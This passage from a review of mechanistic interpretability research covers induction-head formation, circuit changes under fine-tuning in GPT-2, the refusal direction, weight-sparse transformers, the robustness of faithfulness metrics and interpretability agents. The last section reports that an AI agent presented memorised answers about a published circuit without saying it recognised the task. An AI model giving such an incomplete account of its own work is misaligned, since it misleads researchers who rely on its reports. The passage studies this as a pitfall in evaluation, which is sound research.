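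The model first settled at 50% accuracy, choosing at random between the two labels it had seen. Its accuracy then rose abruptly to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

To find out which parts of the model had been slowing the others' learning, the researchers used a method they call clamping. They held chosen activations at ideal values throughout training, so the rest of the model learned as if the parts producing them already worked.

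A small calculation shows why parts that depend on one another can improve suddenly. Suppose that the model's output is a × b × c, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at a rate proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers are 0.1, the rate is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, about 90 times as fast. Each part learns slowly until the others begin to work, and then they all speed up. Singh and colleagues use a version of this example in which a, b and c are vectors.

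Their experiments identified three parts that interact in this way: the previous-token head, the matching of the query to the right position, and the copying of the label. They kept one induction head active and clamped different parts of the circuit:

| Working from the start | Still to be learned | Course of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Abrupt change over about 200,000 steps |
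| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | Abrupt change over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a change over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Using clamping, Singh and colleagues also found that with more character classes, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. With more labels, only copying took longer. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this.

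The finished mechanism used more heads than the task needed. Several of the second layer's eight heads became strong induction heads. Accuracy stayed at around 98% whether the researchers removed the strongest head or kept only that head. Three previous-token heads in the first layer were similarly redundant, and each could support more than one induction head.

When all but one of the second-layer heads were disabled from the start of training, whichever head remained could learn the task alone, but it took longer than the full set. So training seems to use the extra heads because they speed up learning, even if the final model could do the task without them. This redundancy developed without dropout, as it did in Chinchilla.

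### How simple can an induction head be?

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) removed the spare heads by using a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model's task is to find the label of an item in a list of item-label pairs. The items and labels are random vectors, so memorising particular items doesn't help.

Training can provably change this model's weights along only 19 dimensions, however large the model is. If the item vectors have 64 entries, for example, the model has 28 × 64² = 114,688 weights, but 19 numbers are enough to specify any weights it can learn. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that each training step uses the whole data distribution, and that rotating the data leaves this distribution unchanged.

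In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers accounted for the induction head: one for the previous-token head, one for the matching and one for the copying.

When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly faster. They also proved that, under this restriction, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context makes it take about four times as long.

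The result explains how ordinary training can arrive at such a simple mechanism, but the set-up removes most of what could complicate it. The model has no MLPs, and each layer writes its output to a separate part of the vector instead of adding it to what is already there. Predicting real text well also requires a model to learn much more than copying.

Whether a model learns induction may depend more on how much induction helps it predict the data than on any particular property of the data. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reports that models easily learned induction on a synthetic dataset with contexts of only four tokens, and he believes that its usefulness for prediction is the deciding factor. The tasks in both controlled studies fit this view, because randomising the labels leaves a model little besides induction to rely on.

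### Training GPT-2 further on the name task

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on narrower data, can change a circuit that researchers have already located. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences for indirect-object identification. At several stages of fine-tuning, they searched for the circuit again using path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done. The table gives logit differences, and its last column compares the new circuit with the original one in the same fine-tuned model.

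| Passes through the data | Full model | New circuit | Contribution of the new components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The circuit grew from 1.92% of the model after one pass to 2.68% after 100, but most of the improvement came from heads already in it. After 100 passes, the new components contributed only 0.41 of the circuit's 26.65.

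Some heads also changed roles. After three passes, backup head 10.10 behaved like a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also became stronger, although they lower the logit of the right answer.

The new circuits matched the model more closely than the original 26 heads had. The gap was never more than 0.25 in these tests, compared with 0.46 before fine-tuning. But Chhabra and colleagues measured faithfulness on the fine-tuning data. After 100 passes through the same few thousand sentences, the model may have adapted more to their 15 templates than to the task in general.

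They also report that self-repair increased when they ablated name mover 9.9. They suspect that dropout and additional backup heads are responsible, but the increase could also come from a larger direct effect of 9.9 itself. If later components always make up for 60% of a head's contribution, and fine-tuning raises that contribution from 3 to 6, the repair rises from 1.8 to 3.6 even though the model is no better at replacing the head.

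Fine-tuning on the greater-than task strengthened that behaviour as well, but the circuit didn't become more faithful. After three passes, the full model's probability difference was 95% and the circuit's was 84%, so the circuit recovered 88% of the model's performance, compared with 89% for the original circuit. Strengthening a behaviour doesn't necessarily make it more localised, although the two circuits came from different search methods.

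Training on wrong answers also mostly changed the existing heads. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences that ended with the repeated name, as in "John gave a drink to John". Within five passes, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed it. The S-inhibition heads lost nearly all their influence. Retraining the model on correct sentences restored the original mechanism in a stronger form.

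These results suggest that fine-tuning tends to reuse an existing circuit, but further training does not always strengthen it. Versions of GPT-2 that other developers had fine-tuned on instructions, mathematics and WikiText had logit differences of 5.39, 4.50 and 3.46, the last slightly below the original model's. These versions may differ in more than their data, so it is hard to say why the results vary.

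### Did safety training create the refusal direction?

One possible explanation for the refusal direction is that the model can already recognise harmful requests before safety training, and the training teaches it much the same response to many kinds of harm while changing little else in the model. A single signal would then be enough to control that response.

Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, as one would expect if training attached a new response to an existing judgement. Joad and colleagues found that removing the direction for safety refusals left many other refusals in place, so the direction may reflect the uniformity of one kind of training example. But both groups drew their conclusions from chat-trained models, so they can't show which signals existed before chat training or whether more varied training would have produced a different result.

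Refusal isn't necessarily a superficial addition just because further training can weaken it. The title of a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, cited by Chhabra and colleagues, states that fine-tuning "compromises safety, even when users do not intend to". But fine-tuning also took only five passes to reverse GPT-2's preference for the right name, which had developed during the model's original training.

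Comparisons between chat models are only weak evidence of how training produced the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found the direction in all 13 models they tested, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one developer's training recipe. But exceptions such as GPT-OSS-20B can't be attributed to safety training, because the models also differ in other ways.

A controlled test would train two copies of the same base model, which has had no chat training, to refuse the same requests. One copy would be trained on nearly identical refusals, and the other on refusals with a wide range of wordings and reasons. If uniform training produces the single direction, removing one direction from each copy should stop the first from refusing, but the second should still refuse some requests.

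A second experiment could test whether the refusal mechanism existed before safety training. Researchers would add a chat model's refusal direction to the corresponding base model. If the base model then declined requests, safety training probably strengthened an existing mechanism, much as fine-tuning strengthened the name movers.

### Training models to have compact circuits

In all four cases, researchers looked for a compact mechanism in a model that nobody had trained to have one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead used training to encourage compact mechanisms. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so it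 can't easily share a computation with many others.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They held every part of the model outside the circuit at its average value over the training data.

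On average, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar training loss. The circuits were also necessary, since removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance on the tasks.

Part of this difference may come from the researchers' main measure of size, which counts connections. Nearly every possible connection exists in a dense model, so ten inputs and ten neurons would have 100 connections there but perhaps only a handful in a sparse model, even if both circuits used the same number of neurons. The smaller count is still useful, because a complete explanation has to cover every connection.

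The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (single neurons, or single channels that a component reads or writes) and nine connections. An early MLP has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, much as a name mover finds and copies an earlier name. Even these parts are not reserved for one task, since they have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the circuit uses only nine.

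Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This account predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because a given number of brackets produces a lower average in a longer text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues found this error in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

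The successful prediction is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because it concerns inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit. However, they explained only three circuits by hand, each chosen because it looked simple, and each explanation took about a day.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model's circuits more compact but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both compactness and predictions. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

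Researchers are trying to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They train a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of the dense model and back, so that they can study a computation in the sparse version. The results are preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The tests included one of Gao and colleagues' sparse coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. The two story models provide the fairest comparison, because Pythia and the coding model differ in training data as well as sparsity.

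## How the experiments were designed

The same mechanism can look compact or spread out depending on how researchers test it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices researchers make when testing a circuit, including what replaces an ablated part, what counts as a part, and whether to ablate at every token position. It compares seven published studies, no two of which used the same combination of choices.

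Wang and colleagues found that the 26-head name circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* varied their experimental choices and got some scores above 100% and others below 0%. If Wang and colleagues had got such a score, they would have trusted the circuit less and might have included different connections.

### Replacement values

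Wang and colleagues computed a separate average over the three-name prompts for each sentence template. The second token is a name in "When Mary and John went to the store" but a comma in a sentence that opens "Then, Mary and John". Averaging over both templates would mix the two, so ablating a head would also disrupt whatever it contributes to the grammar. Averaging within a template preserves that contribution and removes only information about the names' roles.

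The number of prompts in the average also matters. The original study used about seven per template, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the circuit's score rises steadily as that number grows. Presumably an average over seven prompts still contains traces of their particular names, which interfere with the later heads.

Li and Janson compared replacement values in two ways. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs by how much damage each ablation did on the name task, and checked how well the ranking agreed with one based on individual contrast prompts. They also searched for the best circuit with 1,000 connections under each kind of replacement, and measured its loss, which is how far its predictions were from the full model's. The last column gives this loss as a multiple of the loss with the best constants:

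| Replacement | Rank correlation with contrast prompts | Loss of best circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | – |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 2.6 |
| Value from a random prompt of the task | 0.828 | 8.3 |
| Value from a matched contrast prompt | 1 | 1.5 |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 1 |

A circuit of a given size can therefore seem to explain much more or much less of the model's behaviour, depending on the replacements used. With the best constants, a search found a circuit that was the same size as the published name circuit and had 29% less loss. With the other replacements, it found circuits that had fewer connections than the published one and 84% to 85% less loss.

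Li and Janson count this in favour of the best constants, since the original researchers chose their circuit by working out the mechanism and probably captured the important parts. That argument is reasonable but slightly circular, because it uses the published circuit to support the method that makes the circuit look good. These constants can also help the circuit by supplying anything that all the prompts need, such as the expectation that a name comes next.

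Researchers can damage the prompt instead of the component. They run the model on the damaged prompt, restore one component's output from the original run, and measure how much performance recovers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two kinds of damage: swapping a key word for a similar one, and adding random noise to the word's initial vector.

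Noise disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove. On intact prompts, the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they showed the same pattern with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they placed 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the outputs of the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

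The difference also affects claims about factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, adding noise produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers, which earlier work had taken as evidence that these layers retrieve facts. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject for another one instead of adding noise, the peak was two to five times lower. They don't conclude that the original peak was an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swaps gave the sharper result.

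The results also depend on which word is changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", their searches found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, nearly every version of the search found all three. They suggest that changing the second "John" traces information about which name is right, while changing the opening names shows where the model processes the names themselves.

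### Measures of success

Because a logit difference ignores the rest of the vocabulary, it can make a model look much more reliable than it is at producing the right word, as two studies of GPT-2 small on the name task illustrate:

| | Wang and colleagues | *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100,000, from 15 templates | 300, from four templates |
| Success | The right name scores higher than the repeated name | The first word the model writes is the right name |
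| Success rate | 99.3% | 79.7% |

Suppose the model gives a probability of 40% to "the", 35% to "Mary" and 1% to "John". The original study would count this as a success and the later one as a failure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes its result as within the range that the original study reported. But neither of the original figures, the 99.3% and the average probability of 49%, measures how often the model writes the right name.

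The choice of objects also affects accuracy. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Its accuracy on those 255 was 92.5%. Across five samples of 300 prompts each, accuracy ranged from 79.7%, the headline figure, to 85.7%. In every sample, the model failed on at least 75% of the prompts about the keys.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports whether the output matched the right name, but not what the model wrote when it didn't. The model could easily have continued "John gave the keys to" with "the", even if the name circuit worked normally. It could also have picked the wrong name, an error that Zhang and colleagues found the object in the sentence can cause. Measuring the logit difference on the same prompts would show which happened.

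The logit difference ignores the other words, which can be an advantage for localisation. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the scores of all names without changing the logit difference. A search based on accuracy could include this head, but it would target a broader behaviour.

Probability has a different weakness, because it can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the average probability of the original answer dropped to 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's, which meant an effect below −0.027. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, reached −0.022 and went undetected. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference in the same experiment.

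Researchers also have to decide how to average over prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.05 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit scores 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%.

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before calculating what percentage of the model's logit difference the circuit recovered. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* calculated a percentage for each prompt instead and obtained much higher scores, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. It reproduces the model's average logit difference well, but on many individual prompts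 its logit difference is far from the model's.

### Units

The name circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position and include it only at the positions where it contributes to the behaviour. Both figures are correct, but readers could easily mistake the second for the share of heads in the circuit.

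Testing connections instead of whole heads changes the score. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* replaced only the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This result is awkward because this version of the test comes closest to the circuit the original study described. The circuit seems to leave out connections that work against the right answer in the full model. Scores were consistently lower when the test did not distinguish between token positions.

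Testing several components together can make a localisation look stronger than it is for any one of them. The earlier work on factual recall restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. For groups of three, five and ten layers, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects did. The layers may carry out a computation jointly, or restoring all of them may stop damaged information from passing between them. In either case, the result applies to the group, not to the layer at its centre.

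A better replacement value can reduce the need for such large units. Li and Janson removed the subject of a factual prompt from GPT-2 XL by replacing its initial vectors with the best constant, then restored attention layers at the last token. Restoring layers 30 to 34 together recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% when they used noise instead of the constant. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone, so the method also gave some detail about single layers.

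Smaller units don't necessarily give a simpler account of a behaviour. The greater-than pattern in MLP 10 becomes clear only when researchers add up 100 or 200 neurons, and the single refusal direction in OLMo-3 receives contributions from dozens of heads. Both behaviours are compact in one kind of unit and spread out in another, so a claim that a behaviour is localised is incomplete without the unit.

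### Choosing the best of many candidates

Searching many components for the one with the largest measured effect tends to exaggerate that effect. Suppose that none of 144 heads affects a behaviour, but sampling error gives their measured effects a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The largest of the 144 measured effects will be about 2.6 points on average. If the researchers measure that head again on new prompts, its measured effect will average zero.

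Held-out prompts protect against choosing a candidate that scored well only by chance. The researchers who found the refusal direction used them to choose among layers and token positions. But held-out prompts can't reveal a peculiarity they share with the original prompts. For example, new sentences from the 15 name templates would all have "and" between the names, so they would not show that the position signal depends on this word.

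*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* shows how the strongest feature in a comparison can be misleading. The researchers compared 24,576 sparse autoencoder features on successful and failed prompts. The strongest was about 56 times as active on failures, and its published label linked it to cryptographic keys. The obvious explanation was that GPT-2 had mistaken house keys for encryption keys, which disrupted the name task.

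The feature was more active on failures, and it easily passed a strict correction for the number of features tested, which ruled out chance. To find out whether it caused the failures, the researchers had to remove it. When they did so on the prompts about keys, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of recovering. The feature was apparently more active on failures only because it responded to the word "keys". In the other four samples of prompts, a different feature came first each time.

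Crosbie and Shutova avoided selecting heads on the results they wanted to explain, because they ranked them on repeated random tokens. Their control, which averages over three random choices of heads, changes how the Llama-3-8B results on repeated letters look:

| Heads removed | Drop for induction heads | Drop for random heads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.6 points | 5.4 points | 26.2 points |
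| 3% | 39.8 points | 11.6 points | 28.2 points |

Removing three times as many heads seems to add 8 points of damage due to induction, but the increase is only 2 points once the control is taken into account. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy with 3% of induction heads removed was already close to chance and had little room to fall further. Even so, it shows that a sizeable part of an ablation effect can be damage that comes from removing any heads, whether or not they are induction heads.

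### Testing circuits against random ones

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies the same idea to whole circuits. To look for unnecessary connections, the researchers add a random path to a circuit and then remove one of the new connections. They repeat this thousands of times to measure how much the score changes when a connection doesn't matter. They then remove the circuit's own connections and flag any whose removal changes the score no more than removing the random ones did.

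The table gives the results for six circuits and the results of the two other tests that the greater-than circuit failed. The equality test allows a circuit to outperform the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts.

| Circuit | Equal to the model | Nothing relevant left without it | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a toy transformer | fail | pass | pass |
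| Variable names in Python documentation, in a toy transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The circuits from toy transformers did better than those from GPT-2 small, and induction did best among the trained models. This fits the evidence that induction is an unusually simple mechanism. But the tasks vary along with the models, so it is hard to know how much each contributes to the differences in results.

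A pass in the first two columns is also weaker evidence than a failure. The circuit passes if the test finds no clear difference, either because there isn't one or because the test is too weak to detect it. The researchers did not measure how often their tests miss real differences.

Another test compared the circuits with random ones of various sizes. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, while the two from toy transformers were more faithful than those containing 30%. The higher figure doesn't mean that the GPT-2 circuits are better, because larger circuits pass this test more easily. A random circuit is less likely to contain all of a large circuit by chance than all of a small one. If it includes each connection with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it contains all of a 10-connection circuit 35% of the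 time, but all of a 100-connection circuit only about 0.003% of the time.

The choice of comparison changed one of the ablation results. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. But when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, removing the circuit for Python documentation no longer did clearly more damage.

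### Is there a single right circuit?

A circuit is identifiable if the evidence rules out every other circuit. This is difficult to check in a trained model, because nobody knows which circuit is correct. Researchers can check it in small transformers that they have compiled from a program, since they already know how these work.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* uses a compiled model that calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Zeroing the connection removes this information and breaks the model, which implies that the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another prompt implies the opposite, because the two values are identical and the output doesn't change. Either circuit can be correct, depending on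 whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

In an earlier evaluation, circuit-finding programs seemed to make mistakes because the evaluation compared their output with the wrong circuit. The programs searched by replacing values with those from other prompts, but the evaluation used the circuit that zeroing values would give. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* used the circuit that matched the programs' replacement method and had every program search for connections, all three found the right circuit for both compiled models.

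The name task has the same ambiguity, because with zero ablation the circuit would also include the parts that determine that a name should come next. Even with the same replacement values, the 13-head circuit scored better on faithfulness than the 26-head one.

The results differ mainly on where the circuit ends. In Zhang and Nanda's comparison, the heads detected depended on the kind of damage and the measure used, but all of them were among the original 26. One of them, the duplicate-token head 0.10, appeared with the wrong sign when they used noise. No search recovered the whole circuit, but none pointed to a different mechanism. There is thus better evidence that the most important heads belong in the circuit than that the full list is correct.

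### Rediscovery by AI agents

An AI system that reached the same conclusions from its own experiments might seem to confirm them independently. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system from Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it example prompts and a list of the components in a published circuit, and asked it to work out what each component does. It could inspect attention weights, convert internal vectors into logits, and replace activations with values from prompts it wrote itself.

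One study tested an agent on six published analyses, including those of the name and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. A second language model, GPT-5, judged which published description best matched each of the agent's explanations. The agent did fairly well, though its explanations rarely matched the published work completely. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and could not plan experiments, performed about as well.

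However, Claude could already give at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues prompted it about the name circuit without any experimental results, it correctly listed the three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, four induction heads and two previous-token heads. In a fifth group, the duplicate-token heads, its only error was to include two extra heads, 1.4 and 2.2. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit, so it wasn't independent either.

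The agent never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the paper's original terms, so a reader of its explanations would have had little reason to suspect that it knew the paper. Even on tasks that Claude didn't seem to remember, it could often guess a plausible mechanism, because researchers have described only a few kinds of mechanism.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on memory alone by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy on the name circuit dropped substantially once the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. An agent that only recalled the paper would not have been affected, so this one evidently used its results. With less scrambling, though, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have interpreted the results correctly despite the noise, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

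Agreement with the name circuit is therefore weak confirmation. It is even weaker evidence of localisation, because the agent received the list of components and only had to describe them, so it could not have found that different heads mattered.

An agent's disagreement with a published result can be more informative than agreement, since the agent can't get it by repeating the published answer. For the name task in Pythia-160M, an earlier study had described head 2.6 as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

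The researchers also propose a test that doesn't rely on a published description of what each head does. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They exchanged the matrices that control where each head attends and, separately, those that control what it copies. They then scored how well a grouping puts interchangeable heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the name circuit in GPT-2 small, the published grouping scored 0.21 and random groupings averaged −0.28, which supports the published grouping.

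The agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and the simpler system's averaged −0.08. The simpler system's best run equalled the published score, so reporting only that run would have made the system look as good as the human researchers. The test can show that two heads are interchangeable, but not what they do or whether they belong in the circuit. Independent confirmation would require an agent to find a mechanism in a model whose circuit nobody has published, and to correctly predict the results of ablations before running them.
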